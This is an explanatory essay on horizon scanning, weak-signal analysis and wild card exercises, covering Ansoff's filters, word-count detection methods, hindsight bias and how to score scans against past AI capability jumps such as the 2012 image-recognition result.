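# Would wild card and weak signal methods have flagged past jumps in AI capability?

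## What weak signals, wild cards and horizon scanning are

Futures studies, the field that examines how the future might differ from the present, has three techniques for avoiding surprise. Horizon scanning is a systematic search of many sources for early signs of developments that may matter later. Weak signal analysis deals with the faintest of those signs, called weak signals, which are ambiguous and come before the size and direction of a change are clear. A wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have a large effect if it happened. People begin a wild card exercise by imagining such events instead of starting from evidence.

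Governments and companies use these techniques to watch technology, among other things, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case for them. In autumn 2012, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto won a yearly image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, by a margin far larger than the gains of earlier years. Would any of the three techniques have flagged that result beforehand, or the later jumps in AI capability up to December 2026? The answer depends partly on what each technique requires people to do and on where a warning can get lost.

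### Ansoff's stages and filters

The idea of the weak signal comes from business strategy. Igor Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out that most of the firms that the 1973 oil crisis caught unprepared already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed a lack of such systems for the surprises that had hit one large American company after another since the early 1950s.

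Ansoff argued that if a firm waits for information good enough for ordinary planning, it will meet more and more events as crises, but if it accepts vague information, it has nothing specific enough to plan with. He proposed that firms respond gradually, committing a little at first and more as their knowledge becomes more precise. *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) reproduces the matrix in which Ansoff later set this out, with five levels of knowledge down one side. The right-hand column of the table below applies those levels to an invented manufacturer that depends on oil, in about 1970.

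| Level | What the firm knows | The manufacturer's version |
|---|---|---|
| I | There is turbulence | Something is changing in energy markets |
| II | The source of the challenge | Oil-exporting states want more control over supply |
| III | The shape of the challenge | A cut in deliveries could close two plants for months |
| IV | The possible responses | The plants could switch to coal, or hold larger stocks |
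| V | The outcome of the responses | The firm can estimate what a switch would cost and save |

The other side of the matrix lists six responses: watching the environment, assessing the firm's own strengths and opportunities, reducing its exposure to outside shocks, making its internal arrangements more flexible, building the capabilities it would need, and carrying out a full plan of action. More of these become feasible as knowledge improves. At level I, the manufacturer can cheaply follow energy markets and find out which plants run on oil, but ordering coal boilers would be risky.

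Ansoff's 1982 definition of a weak signal fits this scheme. He meant warnings and developments that are "too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact", or to let the firm settle on a full response. Hiltunen finds the matrix hard to use because somebody has to decide how strong a signal is, and she notes that Ansoff gave no practical examples of his system.

Ansoff's theory also describes three filters that a signal must pass through before an organisation acts on it. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains how they operate in sequence.

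The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to gather information. Nobody inside the organisation perceives what those methods miss. Hiltunen describes a hypothetical company whose managers collect signals just before strategy meetings and only about their own industry. Such a company would miss a change that starts in a different industry.

The mentality filter consists of the beliefs and past experience people use to judge what they see. The American housing bubble may be an example. Danger signs were visible as early as 2001, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals*, but firms such as Northern Rock, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch largely ignored them. Plausibly, the signs did not fit what people in those firms believed about house prices. Profits from the boom may also have given managers a reason to look away, which would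 involve the last filter.

The power filter works through decision-makers, who may neglect or delay news of a change that would reduce their importance. In Ilmola and Kuusi's account of new technologies, a few enthusiasts cannot get adequate funding because those in charge do not share their view of the evidence. The enthusiasts carry on without their managers' full knowledge until the promise of the idea is clear, which the literature calls "bootlegging". A bandwagon phase often follows, in which opinion across the field changes fairly quickly.

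The filters distinguish three failures that look alike from outside. An organisation may not have looked for signals, may not have believed what it saw, or may not have acted on what it believed, and a better search tool fixes only the first of these.

Researchers still disagree about whether a signal has a strength of its own. Ansoff's levels imply that it does, while much of the later work attributes the weakness to the observer. Venugopal (2025), in *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory*, a doctoral thesis that reviews 116 papers, argues that a national scanning programme can grade signals by common criteria, but that inside a single company the grade depends on who is looking. This matters for AI because a specialist may see a well-established trend in results that a civil servant has never heard of.

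A more damaging objection comes from complexity science. Venugopal quotes the foresight researcher Horton, who argues that disruptive events are a normal part of a complex system and need no trigger, so people who always look for weak signals will certainly miss some of what is coming. Derbyshire, another foresight researcher, accepts that cause and effect are too tangled to trace in such systems. He still thinks the search is worthwhile, because feedback and the states towards which a system tends make its behaviour less chaotic than the objection implies. The evidence does not settle the matter, since Venugopal found no long-run study that followed organisations from detecting a weak signal to acting on it and gaining a measurable benefit.

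### Wild cards and gradual changes

The standard definition of a wild card dates from 1992. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, defined it as a possible future development with "a relatively low probability of occurrence" that would probably have large effects if it happened. The American futurist John Petersen popularized the term with his 1997 book *Out of the Blue*, which describes a series of such events. Other writers have compiled their own lists, some of which include AI.

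Both halves of the definition depend on who is judging and when. "Low probability" may describe the event itself, or only what the people who drew up the list knew. Hiltunen addressed this problem in a 2006 article that her thesis reprints. She sorted changes by speed and kept the name "wild card" for the rapid ones. She found that many of the examples in the literature were gradual changes that people had failed to notice.

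The essay *Wild Cards* describes the stock-market crash of 1929 and the Depression that followed as probably the last unanticipated, fast-moving event to shake the world significantly. It also gives the example of environmental decline, which most people perceive as gradual and regular but which could easily produce wild cards. A slow process can thus end in a sudden event, and whether that event counts as a surprise depends on whether anyone was following the process.

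Oliver Markley, a futurist at the University of Houston, later added credibility as a third criterion alongside probability and impact. Looking back at wild cards, he found a point at which experts had come to see the event as a real possibility while everyone else remained unaware or unconvinced. He used global warming as his example.

The distinction matters for AI because a result that a laboratory announces on a single day can look like a wild card even when scores on the same task have been rising for years. If scores were already rising, the result was a gradual change in Hiltunen's sense, and a scan could have found the trend. Otherwise, people could at most have imagined the result and prepared for it.

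### How a horizon scan runs

A committee under the British government's chief scientific adviser defined horizon scanning in 2004 as the systematic examination of threats, opportunities and likely developments, including those "at the margins of current thinking and planning". *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) divides the work into exploration, assessment and application, and adds that there is no agreed standard method. Most scans still follow roughly these steps.

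The team first sets the scope of the scan by settling whose decisions it will serve, which subject it will cover, how many years ahead it will look and how much time the team has. Ilmola and Kuusi argue that an open question brings in more varied signals than a narrow one, because it does not impose the team's own categories on the people who answer. An open question also brings in more noise.

Then the team picks its sources, which may include journals, patents, news, research grant databases and people. Hiltunen asked futurists where they find weak signals, and they valued personal contacts most. *Weak signals*, a guide from Finland's public innovation fund Sitra, recommends exhibitions, conferences and holiday travel, and describes newspaper front pages as a poor source.

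Signals can be collected manually, automatically or by a mixture of the two. In April and May 2004, Ilmola and Kuusi ran a trial in a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow. Staff anonymously submitted observations about recent changes in the business environment. Each participant then rated 40 randomly assigned observations for their relevance to the company's future.

Filtering removes duplicates, old news and items outside the scope. A strict filter will often also discard the weak signals the scan was meant to find, because an odd item from an unfamiliar field looks much like noise. Rowe and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that information consumes attention, and they warn that scanners tend to keep whatever supports their existing beliefs.

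The team then interprets the remaining signals by grouping related ones, looking for the change that might lie behind them and working out what would follow if it continued. Hiltunen advises going back to primary sources at this stage, because publicity can misrepresent its subject. For example, the clothing chain H&M once sold second-hand clothes as "vintage" in about 1% of its shops, but its newspaper campaigns made the practice look far more common. Ilmola and Kuusi propose that group discussion deepens the reasoning about each signal but narrows the range of signals that survive, since a group drifts towards a shared view.

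Teams then rank the items, commonly by scoring their likely impact, probability and urgency. Ansoff sorted issues by impact, then by strength of signal, then by urgency. An issue could then be dropped, monitored further, assigned to a "gradual commitment" project, or made a priority project. He added the gradual commitment option for weak signals. Without some such option, a ranking that rewards high probability necessarily puts weak signals at the bottom.

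Finally, the team reports its findings, usually in periodic updates or an annual document, and repeats the process because findings go out of date. Rowe and colleagues note that scanners tend to be junior staff and may not know what worries the senior managers who will read the report.

### How a wild card exercise runs

A wild card exercise works in the opposite direction, starting with an imagined event that the participants agree to treat as having happened. The oil-dependent manufacturer of 1970 might imagine that the exporting states stop deliveries next winter. Nobody has to believe this will happen, and arguing about its probability at this stage would defeat the purpose of the exercise, which is to get past the mentality filter.

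Next the participants trace the effects. Fuel prices jump and two plants close. Customers put off buying heavy goods, the government rations petrol, and a competitor with coal-fired plants takes market share. They look for the point at which the firm could no longer operate, and for cheap measures that would make that point harder to reach.

In the last step they suppose that deliveries did stop next winter and list what would probably have happened in the months and years before. The list might include joint price demands by the exporting states, governments taking over foreign-owned oil fields, and shrinking spare capacity elsewhere. The scanners then watch for each of these. Rowe and colleagues recommend the same procedure with scenarios, which are longer stories about how a future might come about. The team writes the story, works out which signs should already be visible if it were coming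 true, and looks for them. This eases the scanner's worst difficulty, which is searching for something without knowing what it is.

The remedy has drawbacks. Rowe and colleagues report an objection by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg that managers who have rehearsed certain events may wait for those and overlook others. Recent experience also influences what people can imagine. Some future events give no early signs, in which case the last step yields an empty list and the exercise can only help the firm cope afterwards. The exercise also doesn't by itself produce a date or a probability, so a wild card that later comes true shows only that somebody thought of it, not that they forecast it.

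### Automated detection

Reading thousands of documents by hand is slow, and two analysts may pick out different things. In 2012 Yoon, working with web news, proposed using word counts for the first sorting. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning* (Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier, 2022) explains Yoon's measures and applies them to scientific papers.

Yoon built on a model in which Hiltunen gives every sign of the future three dimensions: how visible it is, how far the underlying issue has spread, and what it means to the person who receives it. He found a count for each of the first two. The number of times a term occurs stands for its visibility, and the number of documents that contain it stands for its diffusion. For term i in period j the formulas are:

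Visibility: DoVᵢⱼ = (TFᵢⱼ / Nⱼ) × (1 − w × (n − j))

Diffusion: DoDᵢⱼ = (DFᵢⱼ / Nⱼ) × (1 − w × (n − j))

TF is the number of times the term occurs in the period, DF is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the number of all documents in the period. Dividing by N prevents a term from appearing to grow merely because people publish more. The second bracket gives recent periods more weight. In it, n is the number of periods and w is a small constant, which Ebadi and colleagues set at 0.05. The latest period therefore has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and so on.

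The analyst then draws two maps. The first plots each term's average number of occurrences on the horizontal axis and the average growth rate of its visibility on the vertical axis. The second does the same with document counts and diffusion. Lines at the medians divide each map into quadrants. Fast-growing terms are strong signals if they are frequent and weak signals if they are rare. Slow-growing terms are well known but not strong if they are frequent, and latent if they are rare. A term counts as a weak signal only if it falls in the weak-signal quadrant of both maps.

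As an invented example, suppose an archive holds 1,000 papers on batteries from each of four periods. "Sodium-ion" occurs 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, in 1, 2, 3 and 6 papers. If w is 0.05, the four weights are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so the term's visibility is 0.0017, 0.0036, 0.0076 and 0.0160. Visibility grows about 9.4 times over three steps, and the cube root of 9.4 gives an average growth factor of 2.11, or 111% per period. Diffusion rises from 0.00085 to 0.0060, or 92% per period. For comparison, "lithium-ion" grows by half each period, from 160 occurrences in 80 papers to 540 in 270, while the counts for "lead-acid" and "zinc-bromine" stay flat.

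| Term | Average occurrences | Growth in visibility | Average papers | Growth in diffusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-ion | 7.5 | 111% | 3 | 92% | Weak signal |
| Lithium-ion | 325 | 58% | 162.5 | 58% | Strong signal |
| Lead-acid | 400 | 6% | 200 | 6% | Well known, not strong |
| Zinc-bromine | 6 | 6% | 4 | 6% | Latent |

The medians are about 166 occurrences and 83 papers, with median growth of 32% on both maps. "Sodium-ion" is below the median for occurrences and papers but above it for growth, which makes it the weak signal. The flat terms show 6% growth only because of the weighting, which raises every term by the same factor here and so doesn't change their order. Using both maps guards against a term that a single paper repeats a hundred times, because the repetition would raise the term's visibility but barely change its diffusion.

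Ebadi and colleagues ran the method on 21,590 publications from 1985 to 2020 about hypersonics, the study of flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. A language model picked out 500 keywords for each of twelve three-year intervals, and 4,366 terms remained after cleaning. The maps yielded 442 signals of the various kinds from these terms, which senior scientists in the field then checked and classified.

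The method is hard to use without that last check, because the dividing lines are medians. About half the terms will count as fast-growing even in a quiet field, and most of those may never become important. Because the method counts words, it can pick up a technique that researchers have begun to name, but not a result that nobody has yet obtained or a familiar technique that suddenly works much better under its old name. Activeness, a simpler measure that European Commission scanners use, has the same limitation. It is the share of all documents on a topic that appeared in the most recent years.

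People still have to judge Hiltunen's third dimension, what the sign means to the person who receives it. Venugopal studied foresight exercises that used machine learning and interviewed experts about it. Novices got some value from the output, but experts seemed to find mostly what they already knew. Ansoff's filters still applied, and machine learning seemed, if anything, to amplify them.

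## How to test a warning method against past surprises

A look-back test applies a method to only the information available before a past event, to check whether it would have warned of that event. No published study appears to have run a full test like this on scanning and AI, although dated scans, forecasts and results all exist. Using them fairly is hard because the tester already knows the outcome.

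### Rules and scores

Each test needs a cut-off date, normally the day before the result became public, and only documents dated before it count. Web pages change, so the tester should look for an archived copy from the time. Laboratories may know of their own results months earlier, but it would be unfair to blame outside scanners for missing unpublished work.

An event counts as a surprise only if someone recorded a forecast beforehand that gave it a low probability or a much later date. People's memories of being surprised don't count. A surprise is also different from a capability jump, which is a large rise in what AI systems can do compared with the earlier rate of progress on the same measure. Forecasters may expect a jump, and steady progress may surprise people who thought it would stall. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament made usable forecasts for some AI results. Where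 no forecast exists, a tester can call an event a jump but not a surprise.

The tester then scores four things. The examples in the table come from imaginary scans made before the oil crisis of 1973.

| Score | What the tester asks | Weak result | Strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Did the scanners name the development? | "Energy" appears as a theme | A cut in oil deliveries appears as an item |
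| Specificity | Could a reader later tell whether it had happened? | "Supplies may become less reliable" | "Exporting states may stop deliveries to some countries within five years" |
| Lead time | How long before the event did a usable warning appear? | Three weeks | Three years |
| False alarms | How many flagged items led to nothing important in the period set for the test? | 199 out of 200 | 4 out of 5 |

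A vague warning fits almost any outcome, so a low score for specificity makes the other scores hard to trust. Specific items also seem to do better. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) reports that the team running a yearly scan of conservation issues found its most successful entries were often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

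Without fixed scoring rules, two people can give the same list of predictions very different scores. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Dan Luu, an engineer who scored the records of several well-known futurists, checked an archived copy of the list Diamandis had cited and got 7%.

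The tester also has to use the same measure as the forecaster. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues looked back at their 2015 scan and concluded that electric vehicles had far exceeded projections. The projection was that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, but they compared it with electric cars' share of sales that year, which was about 5%. The scanners had plainly picked something that grew, but these figures don't show that the projection was too low, because while a technology is new, its share of sales is well above its share of cars on the road.

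### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints experiments from 1975 in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of it. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they probably didn't know about, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, a different outcome for each group, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

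One account described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, which the British in fact won. The table shows the average estimates of one set of students.

| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
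| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who read no outcome. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reading that an outcome had happened raised the odds students gave it by a larger factor when it had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for studies of past surprises.

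Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 for those who read no outcome.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known. Trying to forget the outcome is therefore a poor substitute for dated documents. The bias may also make people too confident about what comes next, because the past seems unsurprising to them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as a "surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

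Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The size of the bias is therefore less certain than it appeared from the 1975 figures, but the precautions against it take little effort.

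Fischhoff's research owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his papers on the subject, he recalls how she analyzed the blame placed on the naval commander, Kimmel, and on President Roosevelt for missing signals amid the noise. The signals were the evidence that pointed to the attack, and the noise was everything else competing for attention. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, because everyone knows which disaster it pointed to, but that it has several conflicting meanings beforehand.

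A collection of overlooked signs proves little. Suppose someone searches the archives after a breakthrough in batteries and finds a paper from three years earlier whose author expected it. A scanner could have read that paper, but the archive may also hold 300 equally confident papers about breakthroughs that never came. People who start from the event have no reason to count those. A fair tester starts with everything the scanners flagged and checks what happened afterward in each case.

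Even experienced scanners tend to review only some of their past issues. Sutherland and colleagues say that their look-back in the 2025 scan summarises issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact". A year later, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues discussed six issues from their 2016 scan, although the team normally publishes 15 a year. One was artificial superintelligence, which they say has developed rapidly, citing AI's current use in conservation work such as identifying species and processing images and sound. These uses are real progress but far from superintelligence, so on this evidence the item deserves a better score for lead time than for specificity.

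Outsiders often can't reconstruct the full list. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, which deals with health technologies, points out that scanners have no standard guidance on reporting how they identify, select and rank items.

### What a flag is worth

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the important topics are. Suppose scanners follow 1,000 topics, of which 20 (2%) will lead to a major jump. They flag 16 of those 20 (80%) and raise false alarms on 98 of the other 980 (10%).

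| | Leads to a major jump | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 flagged topics, 16 matter, which is 14%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

P(jump | flag) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

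These scanners flag four-fifths of the topics that lead to a jump and a tenth of those that don't. But about six flags in seven are false alarms, because only 2% of topics lead to a jump. A flag still raises the chance that a topic will lead to a jump from 2% to 14%, and the lack of one lowers it to below 0.5%. If 0.5% of topics led to a jump instead of 2%, about 4% of flags would be correct.

Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the saving from being prepared, multiplied by the chance that the jump comes, exceeds the cost of preparing. If that chance is 14%, the saving has to be just over seven times the cost to break even. Suppose preparing for one topic costs £10,000 and saves £200,000 if the jump comes. Acting on all 114 flags then costs £1.14 million and saves £3.2 million. Preparing for all 1,000 topics without a scan would cost £10 million and save only £4 million.

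If preparation costs £50,000 per topic, acting on every flag costs £5.7 million and loses money. The scanners can still make a net saving if they first spend £2,000 on a closer look at each flagged topic, as in Ansoff's "gradual commitment". Suppose this second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. On average it keeps 12.8 of the 16 real jumps and 9.8 of the 98 false alarms, so a topic that passes both checks has a 57% chance of being a real jump. The second checks and the preparations together cost about £1.36 million and save £2.56 million.

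The weak point is the assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same enthusiastic press coverage, the second will remove few false alarms. A staged response also needs a longer lead time because of the extra step.

### How scans and long-range forecasts have scored outside AI

Few horizon scanners have the figures to fill in such a table. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) reports that people have rarely tried to assess how well scans identify emerging issues.

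The closest match to the calculation above comes from health care. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, an early warning system for new health technologies, the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. It compared the centre's predictions of impact with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre picked out 71% of the technologies that proved important and correctly passed over 73% of the rest. It was right about 14% of the technologies it expected to matter, the same share as in the invented example, and about 98% of those it expected not to matter.

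Simpson and colleagues considered this accuracy acceptable, but the 71% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. Five successes out of seven would produce almost exactly that interval, so the figure probably rests on a handful of important technologies. The results also seem to describe how well the centre sorted technologies it had already found. If so, the score would not have dropped if the centre never came across a technology and so lost it at Ansoff's surveillance filter.

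*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 338 emerging non-drug technologies that a Spanish programme had identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% of the technologies later received a full assessment, and the programme had identified each of those three years earlier. Three years is a useful warning, but a full assessment shows that officials took an interest in a technology, which is weaker evidence than an effect on patients. The scan itself may also have prompted some of that interest.

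In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed all 15 topics from the first global conservation scan, which they had carried out in 2009. For each topic, they wrote a short review, counted mentions in scientific journals and news media before and after the scan, and scored how its importance had changed. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

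The hit rate is therefore 33%, or 73% if moderate effects count. Some of the topics were obscure at the time. Wintle and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of conservation organisations in which 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. The scan had an annual budget of £9,000, according to The Applied Ecologist's Blog, so a few useful warnings could easily pay for it.

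The review has two weaknesses as a test. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and the scoring required judgement. The review also covered only the topics that the panel had published. The 2026 scan narrowed 96 submitted issues to 15, and a stricter test would also follow rejected issues. If they mattered as often as published ones, the panel's ranking would have added nothing. Wintle and colleagues call for research on issues that scanners missed and that later became important.

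The most favourable results come from long-range military forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from 1990s publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four judging each one. A statement counted as true if the system it described had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. Partial matches earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

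Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in Albright's earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967, which is an argument for trend extrapolation, or forecasting by extending a measured curve.

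Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy. Only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter ones. Much of the gap between this 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast failed if the technology came more than six years early or late. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. Their method therefore could not show when forecasters had expected a technology later than it arrived, which is one of the main ways people might misjudge AI.

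Kott and Perconti also removed statements that were too vague to judge and turned cautious ones ("if research succeeds, this may be possible") into flat predictions. They acknowledge that, more seriously, they did not count technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that no one had forecast. Forecasters could therefore score well and still have missed every important surprise.

### The objection that foresight is not prediction

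Many practitioners would object to this kind of scoring. They argue that foresight is meant to prepare people for several possible futures, which a hit rate doesn't measure. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), the conservation scanners value prediction less than other benefits of their work. Kott and Perconti mention a related view that the consensus a group reaches while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast's accuracy.

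The objection is partly right. A manufacturer that holds larger fuel stocks because its managers once imagined an embargo will also cope better with a rail strike, and a hit rate does not measure that benefit. A warning can also succeed by preventing what it warned of. The 2016 conservation scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice shrank. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. A tester who counts only events would record a false alarm, even if the scan helped bring about the agreement. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether flagging an issue changed what happened to it.

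But scanners also promise early warning. Wintle and colleagues write that horizon scanning "aims to minimise surprises" by foreseeing threats and opportunities, so that policy-makers can respond quickly. The four scores test whether scanners keep that promise. Scanners who don't name the developments that matter, or name them only among hundreds that don't, have not given early warning, however useful their discussions were.

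The claim that scans prepare people also needs evidence, and there is little. The researchers who surveyed conservation organisations in 2010 repeated the survey in 2018 and found that awareness of all 15 topics had grown. But some of the topics were mainstream by then, so awareness might have grown without the scan. A convincing study would compare organisations that used scans with similar ones that did not. Wintle and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested how effectively scans inform policy and investment.

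A warning can prevent the event it predicts, but this should be less of a problem for AI capabilities than for fisheries. A government that expects a new capability can prepare for its effects, but laboratories will usually still develop it, so the tester can still score the warning. Good preparation may prevent harm, however, so the tester should score the warning on whether the capability arrived and record separately what anyone did about it.

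Wild card exercises need a different standard because they don't assign probabilities. If a list contains 100 events that each have a 1% chance of happening within the period, about one should happen, and the other 99 shouldn't count against the list. A tester can fairly ask whether the list named the surprise that occurred, how specifically it did so, and whether anybody prepared for it.

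## Before 2013: official scans, wild card lists and the image-recognition result of 2012

In the six years before the University of Toronto's neural network won the image-recognition contest of October 2012, British and American horizon scanners published long reports on future technology, including what they expected of AI.

### What official scanners wrote about AI

In December 2006 the British government released a batch of horizon-scanning papers that looked as far ahead as 2056. One of them, about 700 words long, drew press attention. It suggested that if robots became intelligent, there might be calls to grant them human rights, and it also discussed robots voting, paying taxes and receiving housing. The roboticist Winfield (2007) writes in *The Rights of Robot* that the scanners gave this one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of 21 to 50 or more years. According to a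 news story carried by Slice of SciFi (2006), however, the paper did not address how likely such robots were to be developed. Both accounts could be right if the star rated the calls for rights and not the technology.

The item describes a legal consequence of AI, but a reader in 2007 could not have used it to decide which research results to watch. Other papers in the batch suggested that drugs to lengthen life dramatically were only about a decade away. The scanners therefore made a bolder prediction about ageing than about AI, and no such drug had arrived by 2016.

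Winfield thought even the robot paper was too bold. He put robots at roughly the level of insects, saw a negligible chance of their having human rights within 20 to 50 years, and compared the paper to a script for the cartoon *Futurama*. Ridicule from a specialist is one way the mentality filter can keep speculative items off an official list, even when the specialist is right about the item.

The robot paper belonged to the Sigma Scan, which covered public policy and social issues. The Foresight and Horizon Scanning Centre (2006) described Sigma as a "scan of scans", so it would tend to miss whatever earlier scans had missed. A sister project, the Delta Scan, covered science and technology. The Institute for the Future (IFTF) helped build it, and IFTF's *Science & Technology Outlook* describes ten expert workshops and a few dozen interviews about developments 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

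The Delta Scan drew on more than 250 experts and produced 100 papers. Some were specific, such as one forecasting that governments, shops and consumers would probably widely use radio tags to track objects by 2015, but these tags were already on the market. The six themes that IFTF drew from the scan, such as "intentional biology" and "lightweight infrastructure", do not name AI. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) reviewed the scan and found it insightful but "not particularly surprising", because most of the topics were well-understood technologies and the scanners had paid too little attention to wild cards.

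SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a contractor, came closer to the subject in *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which it prepared for the US National Intelligence Council. Its staff started with 102 technologies that might strengthen or weaken the United States by 2025 and cut them to six: ways to slow ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots, and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with internet connections). They discussed AI mainly as something robots lacked, and thought truly intelligent robots unlikely by 2025, "the key barrier being AI".

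AI may have been among the other 96 technologies, in which case the analysts saw it and ranked it too low. If it wasn't, the surveillance filter excluded it, and a better ranking method would not have helped.

The analysts treated the speed of AI progress as uncertain and wrote four scenarios around it. In "Lost Patience", AI advances before 2025 but too late to keep robot makers interested, so the advances go into vehicles and consumer electronics instead. This is fairly close to what happened, since phones and cars used image recognition long before capable household robots were common. The analysts also wrote that robots were unlikely to transform geopolitics "unless a massive advance in AI technologies occurs". They were describing a wild card without using the term, but they did not work out what its first signs would be.

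They did give readers ten signposts to monitor for robots in general. These included funding for robotics, moves by companies such as Sony and Microsoft, new technical standards, and toy robots becoming able to do something useful at home, such as fetching an object. None measured how well computers recognised images or speech, so someone who followed all ten through the summer of 2012 would have had no reason to look at the image-recognition contest.

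American defence and intelligence officials had asked the National Research Council's committee how to build a system that would forecast disruptive technologies continuously, so it would be unfair to fault the committee for not listing AI. Its report is still a useful record of what well-informed people took for granted. According to the National Research Council summary, the committee advised dividing the work between people and machines because humans were best at pattern recognition and at interpreting natural language, which was a reasonable description of 2010. The committee mentioned neural networks as a promising tool for making forecasts, but not as a technology whose progress should be forecast.

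Collecting more signals would not have solved the problem by itself. The committee examined X2, an IFTF website where experts posted signs of change, and found that it held 697 signals and 262 forecasts by November 2008. Too few people had rated each forecast for meaningful estimates of likelihood or impact, and the site did not ask for dates. Even if one of the signals had been about neural networks, a decision-maker would have had little reason to pick it out.

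### Wild card lists

Collections of imagined events might have covered what the scans missed. The best known was John Petersen's *Out of the Blue*. Petersen's essay *Wild Cards*, adapted from it, lists four features that all wild cards share: they are global in scope and directly affect the human condition, they could be disruptive for good or ill, no single institution or person can control them, and they move rapidly.

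The 2012 result would have failed this test on the day it came out, when a few hundred specialists cared about the contest and nobody outside the field felt any effect. Petersen's features select events that have already become enormous, so a list built on them will tend to miss the beginning of a development.

An entry such as "machines think like humans" names the theme but gives no date, mechanism or list of preceding signs, so it scores close to zero for specificity and provides no measurable lead time. It would become useful only if somebody worked backwards from it, as in the last step of a wild card exercise, and asked what machines would have to do first. Recognising ordinary objects in photographs would be an obvious answer, and the yearly contest scores would then have been worth watching.

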